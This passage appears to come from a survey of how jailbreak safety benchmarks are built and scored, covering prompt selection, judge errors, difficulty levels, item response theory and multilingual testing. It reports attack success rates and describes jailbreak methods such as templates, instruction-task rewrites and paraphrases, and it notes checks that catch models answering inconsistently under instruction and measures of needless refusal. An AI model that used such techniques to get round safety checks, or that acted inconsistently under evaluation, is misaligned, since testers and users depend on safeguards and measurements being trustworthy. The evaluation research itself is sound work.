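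High separability doesn't mean that the models are in the right order, either. A set of prompts that consistently misled the judge about one model could separate that model clearly from the others and still rank it wrongly. Zhang and colleagues adapted the measure from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a study of tests for general chat ability. That study reported a separability of 87.4% and 90.8% agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from more than a million human preferences. Jailbreak Distillation also measures separability, but it has no outside ranking of model safety to compare its results with.

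A benchmark maker can also choose requests that most models answer safely. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 plain requests on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each category of harm, they ranked these by the number of models that had responded safely and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, favouring short, clear requests that would suit many kinds of attack. This selection leaves room for jailbreaks to increase unsafe responses, which is the effect the benchmark measures. However, it applies only to the seed requests. For each attack, Maple and colleagues chose the settings with the highest ASR on three models and about 15 separate requests.

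### What a score on selected prompts estimates

The main objection to selecting prompts that succeed is that the resulting score does not estimate how often a model fails in use, because neither ordinary users nor attackers draw their requests from the selected set. In the experiment above, average ASR was 53.1% under one selection rule and 81.8% under another, with the same ten models, attacks and pool of prompts. The 81.8% estimates how often these models fail on prompts that had already succeeded against several small models, in the areas of harm where such prompts were easiest to find.

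Even the figure from randomly selected prompts does not measure how often a model fails in use, because the prompts come from four attack methods in proportions set by the researchers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which requests matter and under what conditions the attacker works. Selecting prompts because they succeeded changes both the requests and the conditions.

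Selection can also affect a baseline. Every MLCommons seed request had already drawn unsafe responses from at least two screening models. The 11.08% that Maple and colleagues measured on plain requests partly reflects that selection, so it doesn't show how often the tested models answer harmful requests in general.

A selected benchmark may still rank models correctly, just as a hard exam may rank doctors correctly without showing how often they err in practice. That depends on whether the way the prompts were selected favors some models over others.

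### Selecting the judge's mistakes

When a benchmark maker keeps the prompts that a judge marked as successful, some will be ones the judge got wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts work against a development model, and that the judge flags 90% of the prompts that work and 10% of those that don't. It will flag 90 prompts that work and 90 that don't, so half of the selected prompts are mistakes. If 530 of the 1,000 prompts work, only about 9% of the selected prompts are mistakes. The problem is therefore worst when few prompts work, as is the case with well-protected models.

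*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the effect in attacks that try many times and stop at the first response the judge flags. For several attack methods, the expected attack success rate dropped significantly once the calculation accounted for the judge's false alarms. The paper proposes collecting several flagged responses for each harmful behaviour.

Rank by success has a similar safeguard, because a prompt needs successes on several development models to score well. This removes accidental judging errors, but not those that a prompt causes every time, for instance by drawing out responses that sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. Testing on new models doesn't reveal such errors if the same judge scores the responses. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge for conversations against three human annotators on 100 examples, and it agreed with the majority on 98. For single prompts,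 they relied on an earlier study of the judge's instructions and ran those instructions on Llama 3.3 70B. They avoided Llama 3.1 because it was one of the models under test, although the two versions are closely related.

### Does selection disadvantage some models?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied whether it is fair to select test items with the help of models. They used 18 language models and four tests of language understanding. They filtered out the easy questions with one model at a time, then tested all the models on the remaining questions. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

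The models' ranking also changed depending on which model had done the filtering. A model tested on questions it had helped to filter fell several places in almost every case, and never rose. Human annotators also agreed least on the questions that survived, so the comparison came to depend on the most doubtful items. Phang and colleagues suggested filtering with several different models to spread the disadvantage, but expected that this would still favor doubtful items.

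Jailbreak Distillation uses several development models, and Zhang and colleagues tested for remaining bias. They removed one model family from the development set, rebuilt the benchmark with the rank-by-success method, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on evaluation models from that family. If the original selection had been unfair to the family, the ASR should have fallen.

| Family removed | Evaluation model | ASR before | ASR after |
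|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B with built-in defence | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

The changes are small, and only one of the four models moved in the ranking, by one place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of significant bias. That is a fair reading, but the test is weak. All four ASRs fell, as they would if the objection were correct, and three started above 90%, where even a real disadvantage would barely show. The comparison also lacks a control. A benchmark built with fewer development models might be slightly less effective against every model, in which case the small drops would not be caused by model family.

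The check doesn't cover the models that wrote the prompts. Gemma 7B was one of the attacker models, so removing Gemma 2 from the development set doesn't remove the Gemma family's influence on the prompts. GPT-4 wrote some of the prompts and GPT-4o was among the models tested, but no experiment examined whether that relationship affected the scores. The researchers also couldn't test for bias against OLMo, because the evaluation group included no OLMo model.

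The question matters more for conversations, because a fixed conversation includes a development model's replies. The attack might work less well on another model that would not have written those replies. Zhang and colleagues tested this for one attack by swapping conversations among the four development models, and found that conversations were not notably more effective on their original model.

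The simplest protection is to bar every model used in construction from the test. Maple and colleagues adopted this rule and still missed one case. A version of Qwen2.5 7B had helped to generate the prompts for one of the 11 attacks, and they noticed only after running the tests that the same model was among the eight being ranked. They kept it and calculated the largest possible effect. If R is the model's unsafe rate over all 11 attacks, leaving out one attack can lower the rate by at most

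(1 − R) / 10.

For a model with an unsafe rate of 40%, that is six percentage points. Maple and colleagues report that the correction would not change Qwen's grade. However, Qwen was also one of the three models they used to choose the attack settings. That could have raised its unsafe rate on the other ten attacks too, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

### Does the ranking survive a rebuild?

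A renewable benchmark is useful only if the new edition ranks models much as the old one did, apart from real changes in the models. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt theirs in five ways and compared each ranking of the ten evaluation models with the original. They counted the pairs of models that had swapped places, d, and computed Kendall's rank correlation, which for 45 pairs is

τ = 1 − 2d / 45.

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

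| Change to the benchmark | Pairs swapped | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 1 | 0.956 |
| No Gemma development model | 2 | 0.911 |
| No OLMo development model | 2 | 0.911 |
| No Llama development models | 3 | 0.867 |
| None of the original 500 prompts | 4 | 0.822 |

These correlations are high partly because the original benchmark clearly separated 32 of the 45 pairs of models, and such pairs seldom change order. If those 32 had kept their order and the other 13 had been ordered at random, about 6.5 pairs would have swapped on average, giving a correlation of about 0.71. The actual correlations are higher than that, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with zero suggests. The swaps are probably between models with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer or regulator is choosing between.

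The last row comes closest to a real renewal, because a new edition would replace all the old prompts, and it shows the most swaps. But the seed requests, attack methods and selection rule stayed the same, so an error in any of them would reappear in the new ranking. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the models' ranking under rank-by-success selection with their ranking under random selection, which would show directly whether selecting on success changes the order of the models.

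A more thorough rebuild can change the ranking much more. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) replaced every prompt in a 2024 safety benchmark with one written by GPT-5.4-mini, and added 21 categories of harm. Half of the new prompts are plain requests, and half use a single jailbreak technique. The same judge scored 14 models on the English prompts of both editions, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Two models had perfect scores both times because their providers' filters blocked every prompt. Among the other 12, 15 of 66 pairs swapped places in the published scores, which gives a rank correlation of 0.55.

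Many of those swaps are between models whose scores differ by a few hundredths, so they could be due to chance. Chance can't explain Kimi K2's drop from 0.81 to 0.62, which moved it from second place among the 12 models to seventh. The old prompts may have become too familiar to the model, or the new prompts and categories may happen to test its weak points. We can't tell from the scores alone which edition ranks it correctly.

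## Do difficulty levels assigned in advance match how often models fail?

Jailbreak Distillation selects prompts by their results on development models. Many other benchmarks give prompts a level before any model has answered them. This takes little work, and the levels don't depend on which models the maker tested. But the levels are based on the prompt alone, and difficulty in a jailbreak benchmark means how often models fail on it. Benchmark makers have set levels by how much reasoning a prompt demands, how many jailbreak techniques it contains, or how its text scores on automatic measures. The levels based on reasoning match average failure rates fairly well, but published results give little support for the other two kinds.

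### Levels of reasoning complexity

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Strata-Sword*, a Chinese and English benchmark from Alibaba, sorted 15 attack methods by how much reasoning a model needs to find the harmful aim. They considered three properties:

- Logical depth is the number of reasoning steps between the text and its aim.
- Linguistic ambiguity is how far the wording hides the aim.
- Task overhead is the extra work, such as programming, that the model has to do to reach the request.

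Level 1 consists of plain harmful requests. Level 2 methods have a mild form of one property, such as one or two reasoning steps. Level 3 methods have either a strong form of one property, such as more than three steps, or mild forms of two properties. A method with exactly three steps fits neither definition, so two people could assign it to different levels.

The Level 1 prompts are 100 requests from AdvBench, which the researchers also translated into Chinese. They used six methods to turn these into 100 Level 2 prompts in each language. Level 3 has 200 English and 100 Chinese prompts from eight methods, only three of which appear in both languages. The researchers tested 23 models and used another language model as the judge. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), counted over prompts.

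| Models | Language | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 open-source models | English | 23.8% | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| 6 open-source models | Chinese | 28.3% | 40.7% | 70.1% |
| 12 open-source reasoning models | English | 4.5% | 10.8% | 48.2% |
| 12 open-source reasoning models | Chinese | 4.3% | 16.1% | 35.3% |
| 5 closed models | English | 0.2% | 5.8% | 30.2% |
| 5 closed models | Chinese | 0.8% | 12.2% | 28.7% |

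The averages rise with the level in every row. Each of the 23 models also failed more often on Level 3 than on Level 2 in both languages, which is good evidence that those two levels are in the right order.

Failure rates rise less reliably from Level 1 to Level 2. In English, Mistral-Large failed on 30% of prompts at Level 1, 26% at Level 2 and 81.5% at Level 3. The first two levels have 100 prompts each, so the four-point drop between them could be chance. Vicuna-7B's failure rate on the Chinese prompts fell from 73% at Level 1 to 51% at Level 2, which is unlikely to be chance.

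The levels also affect models very differently. In English, Vicuna-7B failed on half of the plain requests and Qwen3-8B on 2%, yet both failed on about 74% of the Level 3 prompts. The chat version of GPT-5 failed on none of the plain requests, 3% of the Level 2 prompts and 48.5% of the Level 3 prompts. At Level 3, GPT-4o failed on 35% and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-preview on 9%. Plain requests alone would have shown no difference between these three models, which is a good reason to report results by level.

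Within a level, success depends heavily on the method. Two of the six Level 2 methods succeeded clearly more often than the others. One of them places the request inside a template, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it worked because the template was new and absent from the usual public collections. Novelty isn't one of their three properties. At Level 3, the method that spreads a request over several turns did relatively poorly, perhaps because the researchers merged all the turns into one message. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were also vulnerable to different Level 3 methods.

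The new template may explain part of the rise from Level 2 to Level 3. Three of the five English methods at Level 3 combine a template with something else. If the researchers reused the new template in those methods, the prompts would succeed more often for a reason unrelated to complexity. Comparing each combination with the template alone, on the same seed requests, would show whether the template is responsible.

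### Counting the techniques

For DiagSafe, Li and colleagues defined difficulty by the number of jailbreak techniques in a prompt. They told the generating model to write ten prompts at a time: two easy ones with no technique, three medium ones with one technique, and five hard ones that combine two or three.

A count of techniques is easy to specify, but it treats them all as equally strong. It also ignores the length of a conversation, although the models' unsafe rate rose from turn to turn in DiagSafe's conversations. After the prompts were written, another model inspected them and rewrote the poor ones, including any that asked for too little to be a real test. A rewrite could add or remove a technique, so the assigned level may no longer match the finished prompt.

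Li and colleagues publish unsafe rates by category of harm, attack form, language and conversation turn, but not by difficulty level. Attack form is the closest substitute, because the first set of prompts consists of plain requests, prompts with one jailbreak template, and prompts with combined templates. If the number of templates predicted difficulty, the template prompts should have caused clearly more failures than the plain requests. The unsafe rate did rise clearly for some models, but it rose only marginally for two Qwen models and fell for MiniMax-M3.

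The second set of DiagSafe prompts is a harder test of whether the number of jailbreak techniques predicts failure. Its makers took plain requests from the first set, which used no technique, and placed them inside ordinary instruction tasks. Rewriting the requests this way raised every model's unsafe rate, by a median factor of 5.3, and eight of the 11 models failed on more than 40% of the rewritten prompts. If the instruction task counts as one technique, these prompts would be rated medium, below the combined templates. Li and colleagues suggest that following instructions and refusing harmful requests compete in current training, so a detailed task makes the model more likely to comply.

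A multiple of this kind can mislead, because it is largest for models that started with a low rate. The five models that the researchers tested later show this:

| Model | First set | Instruction tasks | Increase in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.3% | 20.2% | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Hy4-Preview | 3.9% | 30.6% | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.8% | 47.5% | 41.7 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 20.9% | 11.4 | 2.2 |
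| Kimi-K3 | 14.9% | 53.5% | 38.6 | 3.6 |

Kimi-K3's unsafe rate rose by a smaller factor than Qwen3.8-27B's, but by more than twice as many percentage points. The models also rank differently on the two sets. GLM-5.3 was less safe than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the first set but much safer on the instruction tasks. Part of this difference may be due to the settings, because GLM-5.3's reasoning can't be switched off and the other models ran without reasoning.

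The comparison between the two sets is also imperfect because the first includes conversations and template prompts, while the second was made by rewriting plain requests. The second set also went through a stricter check, in which a model sent back rewrites that had softened the harmful aim, for up to three rounds. Of 1,811 candidates, 991 passed in the first round and another 575 after revision. Some of the increase may therefore come from firmer demands for harmful content.

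The failure rate also depends on the seed request, which a count of techniques leaves out. Qwen3.6-27B failed on 13.3% of the instruction tasks about sexual content and 31.7% of those about intellectual property.

### Scoring the text alone

Hossain and colleagues set difficulty levels with OPTIMUS, a score that combines their filter's two automatic measures, which are closeness in meaning to the seed request and apparent harm. The score is highest for a prompt that keeps the seed request's aim without copying the request, and looks somewhat harmful but not openly so. Cut-offs divide the prompts into four tiers: failed, weak, moderate and optimal.

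The researchers compared the score with attack results for 500 prompts in 13 categories of cyberattack. The average score by category ranged from 0.232 to 0.334, but the attack success rate hardly varied. It was 100% in 11 categories, 99.7% in one and 97.4% in the other, which means the attack failed on two of the 500 prompts.

The same table gives the share of moderate and optimal prompts in each category. These shares imply that 206 prompts were in the two lowest tiers, "weak" and "failed", and at least 204 of them succeeded.

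Hossain and colleagues conclude that OPTIMUS measures how well a prompt hides its aim, which the attack success rate (ASR) can't, and that it predicts the quality of an attack in practice. The first conclusion may be right, but the table can't support the second because nearly every prompt succeeds, which leaves almost no variation in success to predict.

Comparing the tiers under a stricter definition of success would test the score better, because it might leave more room for differences between them. The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals. For prompts written by one of their trained models, 98% of responses passed this test, but HarmBench's classifier found harmful behaviour in only 46%.

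The way the researchers chose the two underlying measures doesn't show that the score is accurate, either. They tried nine pairs of scoring models and judged the best pair to be the one that gave the prompts the highest average score. That pair may not be the best at predicting which prompts work.

A score of this kind can still flag a prompt that has drifted from its seed request, or one so openly harmful that a simple input filter would catch it. It also costs little and doesn't expose the prompts to any target model.

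A score based only on a prompt's text can't establish difficulty, because difficulty also depends on the target model. Such a score gives each prompt a single value, but the plain requests in Strata-Sword were hard for Vicuna-7B to withstand and easy for Qwen3-8B. The score also stays the same when developers train their models to resist the technique. At best, it predicts average difficulty across a group of models. A benchmark maker can test that prediction by scoring the prompts first, running them on models that had no part in the scoring, and checking whether failures become more common from each tier to the next. These runs measure difficulty, which item response theory can estimate more precisely.

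### When the level and the method change together

Strata-Sword assigns each attack method to one level, so comparing levels means comparing different groups of methods, and the result depends on which methods the maker happened to include. For example, if four of six Level 2 methods succeeded 5% of the time and the other two succeeded 30% of the time, the average would be 13.3%. Replacing one of the strong methods with another weak one would lower the average to 9.2%, even though the definition of the level hadn't changed. To remove this uncertainty, the maker would have to add methods rather than write more prompts with the same six.

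*MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) contains both a good and a bad example of how to avoid this problem. It tests whether models that process both text and images recognise prejudice. The models choose among five answers rather than write harmful text, so guessing gives an accuracy of 20%, and a higher accuracy is better.

The easy questions come from Twitter posts that human annotators marked as hateful. The medium questions come from a new, largely machine-written collection in which the prejudice appears only when the reader combines the text with the picture. The hard questions are the medium questions preceded by a series of toxic example answers.

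| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard (fewest examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 92.0% | 32.5% | 22.6% |
| BLIP2 | 84.3% | 40.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 74.3% | 60.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 62.9% | 67.2% | 37.6% |

The source, the style and the kind of prejudice all change between the easy and medium questions, so it is unclear what makes the medium ones harder. For the smaller Qwen2-VL model, they weren't harder. Only the examples change between medium and hard, and all six models that Jin and colleagues tested at both levels did worse on the hard questions. A maker of jailbreak prompts could similarly keep the seed requests the same and change one property at a time.

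### Techniques that models have learned to refuse

Developers can train their models against published jailbreaks, so a model may resist a complicated but well-known technique better than a simple new one. This could explain both the new template's success in Strata-Sword and MiniMax-M3's lower unsafe rate on DiagSafe's template prompts.

Maple and colleagues note that a developer may train a model to reject any prompt with the typical features of a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Each familiar technique added to a prompt could then make it easier for that model to recognise and refuse. The researchers also could not reproduce some of the published success rates for the attacks they used. One reason is that definitions of success differ, but some attacks are also several years old, and newer models may resist them better. A prompt's difficulty level can therefore become wrong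 as models change, even if the prompt stays the same.

Some templates still work, however. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template jailbreaks were one of the two categories with the highest success rates. Maple and colleagues had chosen the most successful settings for each attack, whereas DiagSafe's generator wrote its prompts from a general list of techniques. Two prompts in the same category can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

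The choice of target models matters as well. Jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate of the three smaller models in the MLCommons test by about 21 percentage points on average. The average increase for all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger ones must have stayed about the same:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points.

The same attacks would look hard to withstand in a test of the small models and harmless in a test of the large ones.

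### Models that don't understand the prompt

A complex prompt can also fail because the model doesn't understand it. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, describes two cases in which the judge rated a response safe although the model had simply misunderstood the request. It recommends testing comprehension first, then measuring safety on the inputs the model understood.

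A simple formula shows how this can reverse the order of the levels. Let u be the share of prompts that the model understands, and a the share of those to which it gives a harmful answer. If a prompt that the model misunderstands never produces a harmful answer, then

ASR = u × a.

Suppose a model understands 90% of the Level 2 prompts and gives harmful answers to 30% of those, for an ASR of 27%. At Level 3 it understands only 50% of the prompts but gives harmful answers to half of those, so its ASR is 25%. The model looks slightly safer at Level 3, even though it refuses fewer of the prompts it understands. Misunderstanding might explain why Vicuna-7B, a small and early model, scored as safer on the Chinese prompts at Level 2 than on the plain ones. The published results can't confirm this, because the judge recorded only whether each response was safe.

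*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It compares how often ten open-weight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, refuse 200 harmful requests and versions of them that keep the meaning but change the way the text is written. Averaged over the models, refusal rates fell from 93–98% on the originals to 25–48% on the rewritten versions.

When models didn't refuse the rewritten requests, they seldom gave harmful help. Between 52% and 64% of the responses to these requests were off topic, and no combination of model and rewriting produced specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of responses. The ASR here would be high if the judge counted every non-refusal as a success and very low if it counted only harmful content, so misunderstanding can raise or lower an ASR.

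Bin Safi then tested comprehension separately. Each model saw a rewritten request and chose among four possible meanings. Bin Safi read the choice from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. In six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting, the model failed a check of whether it could handle this type of question. In the other 12, the models identified the meaning 22 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they addressed the request in normal use, whether by answering or by refusing. Qwen3-4B, for example, identified the meaning of 78.5% of the requests in one rewritten form but refused only 5% of them.

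Many of these models could therefore work out what the request meant but didn't do so when they simply responded to it. When the models had to restate the request in its original form before answering, refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations.

This complicates the advice to test comprehension first. A separate test measures what a model can understand when asked, which may be much more than it understands while responding. Using that result as u in the formula above would make u too high and the estimate of a too low. It is safer to judge comprehension from the response itself. Bin Safi used four labels for this: refusal, on topic, off topic and unusable. Reporting all four at each difficulty level would show whether a benchmark's hardest prompts overcome refusals or merely confuse the model.

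Better understanding doesn't always make a model less safe. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, addressed more of the rewritten requests than most of the smaller models did, and nearly always did so by refusing. It refused more often than any other model on two of the three kinds of rewriting. But these rewritings change only the written form of a request, and larger models might respond differently to prompts that require several steps of reasoning.

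## How can difficulty be measured from the models' own responses?

A benchmark maker who has tested a group of models can measure a prompt's difficulty instead of predicting it. The simplest measure is the share of models that give a harmful answer to the prompt. If six of ten models do, its difficulty is 60%.

This share depends on which models the maker tested. Ten early open-weight models might all fail on a prompt that ten recent closed models all withstand, so its difficulty would be 100% in one test and 0% in the other. The share also doesn't show which models failed. If P breaks the six least safe models and a third prompt, R, breaks the six safest, both have a difficulty of 60%, even though P ranks the models correctly and R ranks them in reverse.

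Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the study of human exams, uses the whole pattern of responses to jointly estimate how difficult each prompt is, how safe each model is, and how sharply each prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

### The two-parameter model

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, treats a jailbreak prompt as an exam question and a safe response as a correct answer. The probability that a model responds safely is then

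P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, here its safety. A higher value means a safer model.
- b is the prompt's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When θ and b are equal, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely.
- a is the prompt's discrimination. The larger it is, the faster the chance of a safe response rises as θ passes b.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

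For a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with a = 2, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 0.88, if the prompt's difficulty is 0. It falls to σ(−2), or 0.12, if the difficulty is 2.

Discrimination, a, determines how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A less safe model with θ = −1 has a 0.12 chance of responding safely to the easier prompt, compared with 0.88 for the first model. If a were 0.5 instead of 2, the chances would be 0.38 and 0.62, and a single response would be much weaker evidence of which model is safer.

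θ, a and b can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate them from a grid with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, where 1 marks a safe response and 0 an unsafe one. Software finds the values that make this grid most probable. The predictions depend on θ and b only through the difference between them, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. By convention, the average ability is set near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. A prompt with a difficulty of 2 is therefore hard for models like the ones tested.

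Because models and prompts share a scale, a tester can compare two models that answered different prompts by estimating each model's θ from the prompts it answered. An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't allow this comparison.

Reporting only an ASR also assumes that a model's average score contains everything the test reveals about its ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only if all items have the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. A stricter criterion, which penalises every extra parameter heavily, still favoured the simpler model with equal discrimination on seven of them. The average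 score is therefore a rough summary that still has some use.

### Adaptive and shortened tests

The formula also shows how much one response reveals about a model's ability. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of responding safely. With a = 2, a prompt that the model has an even chance of withstanding carries an information of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the prompt's difficulty is three units below the model's ability, P is 0.9975 and the information is about 0.01. A tester would need about a hundred such easy prompts to learn as much as from one well-matched prompt. The same is true of prompts that are far too hard, which is why choosing the most successful prompts for Jailbreak Distillation made it harder to tell models apart.

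An adaptive test uses this result to choose prompts for each model:

1. The tester starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability.
2. The program picks the prompt that carries the most information at that estimate.
3. The model responds, and a judge scores the response.
4. The program updates the estimate and picks the next prompt.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it falls as information accumulates. Ten well-matched prompts with an information of 1 each give a standard error of about 0.32.

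Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, with 29 to 82 models per benchmark. They estimated the prompts' parameters from most of the models and tested the method on ten others, repeating the process with at least 70 random splits of the models. The table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed for its ranking of the models to have a correlation of about 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking, and how well the same number of randomly chosen prompts did.

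| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Random selection did as well as the adaptive test on HarmBench and better on the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

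An adaptive test gives each model different prompts, which makes results harder to publish and check, so Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets from the most informative prompts. Excluding HarmBench, the subsets that reached the target needed 0.2% of the prompts in AIR-Bench and between 8% and 20% of those in other benchmarks.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to 192 models and 5,067 usable items. They built three fixed tests of 25 items each, which together make up less than 2% of the suite. For refusal of harmful requests, the 25 selected items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.94, but 25 random items reached 0.90. On three benchmarks, including HarmBench, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the scores with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. At 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

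Much of the reduction in test length therefore comes from redundancy in the benchmarks. Careful item selection helps most when the test is very short, such as when a developer wants to check a model every day during training. But a test of 25 items is too short to support separate scores for a dozen categories of harm, and it reproduces whatever errors the full benchmark contains.

IRT hardly changes the order of the models. Spagliardi and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.97 between estimated ability and the plain safety score on every benchmark. But IRT does spread out the models near the top. On the Anthropic crowdworkers' attacks, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 had estimated abilities almost five units apart.

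On 1,000 prompts, those scores correspond to 43 and 1 unsafe responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses would add about ten to each count, so large distances between the safest models can depend on a few doubtful verdicts.

The estimates can also expose a model that behaves differently on some prompts. It might withstand hard prompts and fail on easy ones, which is improbable for a model of any single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on part of a test. A check for improbable patterns flagged at least 80% of these runs, at a setting that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. When the models were cautious on every prompt, the check flagged only 35% of runs, because the results looked like those of an ordinary, safer model.

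### Is there a single scale of difficulty?

The two-parameter model gives each prompt one difficulty and each model one ability, which makes sense only if the prompts test mainly one thing. If model A withstands technique X but not technique Y, and model B does the reverse, the prompts that are harder for A are easier for B, so no single set of difficulties is right for both.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate dimensions with factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same models do well. They used the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three groups were:

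- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, a similar set called SORRY-Bench, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests whether changes of style weaken refusals. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, belongs to the same factor but runs in the opposite direction.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions.

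The statistical criteria disagreed about the third factor, and the researchers regard only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established. The third is also doubtful because AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight scored by searching for fixed strings of text, so they may group together partly because of how their responses were scored. It is also odd that Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA, since Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests.

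Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This is because a model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the harmful requests in the first two benchmarks and lower on the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the three scores cancels out much of what they measure.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, used a form of item response theory (IRT) with several dimensions to analyze how 100 open-weight models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without specifying which benchmarks were about safety, it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning.

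Three collections of jailbreak prompts correlated strongly with the safety dimension (0.90 for WildJailbreak, 0.91 for JailbreakTrigger and 0.88 for Do-Anything-Now, ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary in this kind of analysis). But 250 of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts are harmless and test for needless refusals, and these correlated more with general reasoning, as did HarmBench's copyright requests. A single score for either benchmark therefore mixes prompts related mainly to safety with prompts related more to general reasoning.

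The number of dimensions thus depends on what goes into the analysis, as Ai2 acknowledges. There are several when the material includes truthfulness and harmless requests. For a set of only harmful requests, one scale may be a reasonable approximation, and the three jailbreak collections support this.

That evidence is coarse, however. If 100 models range from very unsafe to fairly safe, their general differences in safety could easily outweigh differences between techniques, but the techniques may matter more among a few well-protected models. In Strata-Sword, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were vulnerable to different methods at the same level. A benchmark's maker can check for this by estimating difficulty separately for each technique and seeing whether the models rank in the same order each time. Harmless prompts should have their own scale whatever the result.

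### Separating the request from its language

A prompt can be hard because of what it asks or how it asks it. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for translated prompts. The study used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages, and tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. It collected ten responses to every prompt from each configuration, or about 1.9 million responses.

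Their model adds three terms to the basic formula:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

Here b is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ (gamma) is the difficulty that the other language adds to every prompt, and τ (tau) is the further difficulty it adds to this particular prompt. δ (delta) is the model's own advantage or weakness in that language. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

In the earlier example, the model with θ = 1 responds safely in English 88% of the time to the prompt with a = 2 and b = 0. If another language has γ = 0.2, the prompt has τ = 0.7 in that language, and δ = 0, the chance falls to σ(2 × 0.1), or 55%. Most of the drop comes from the prompt's effect in that language (τ), not from the language in general (γ).

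If every prompt is harder in Thai, either γ or 315 separate values of τ could account for it. To prevent this ambiguity, the researchers chose 40 anchor prompts whose relative difficulty changed little between languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values were small.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 versions of Grok. Earlier studies had found models less safe in languages with little training data. The researchers also found errors in the dataset by checking some of the largest values of τ. Six were severe mistranslations, including one that turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up.

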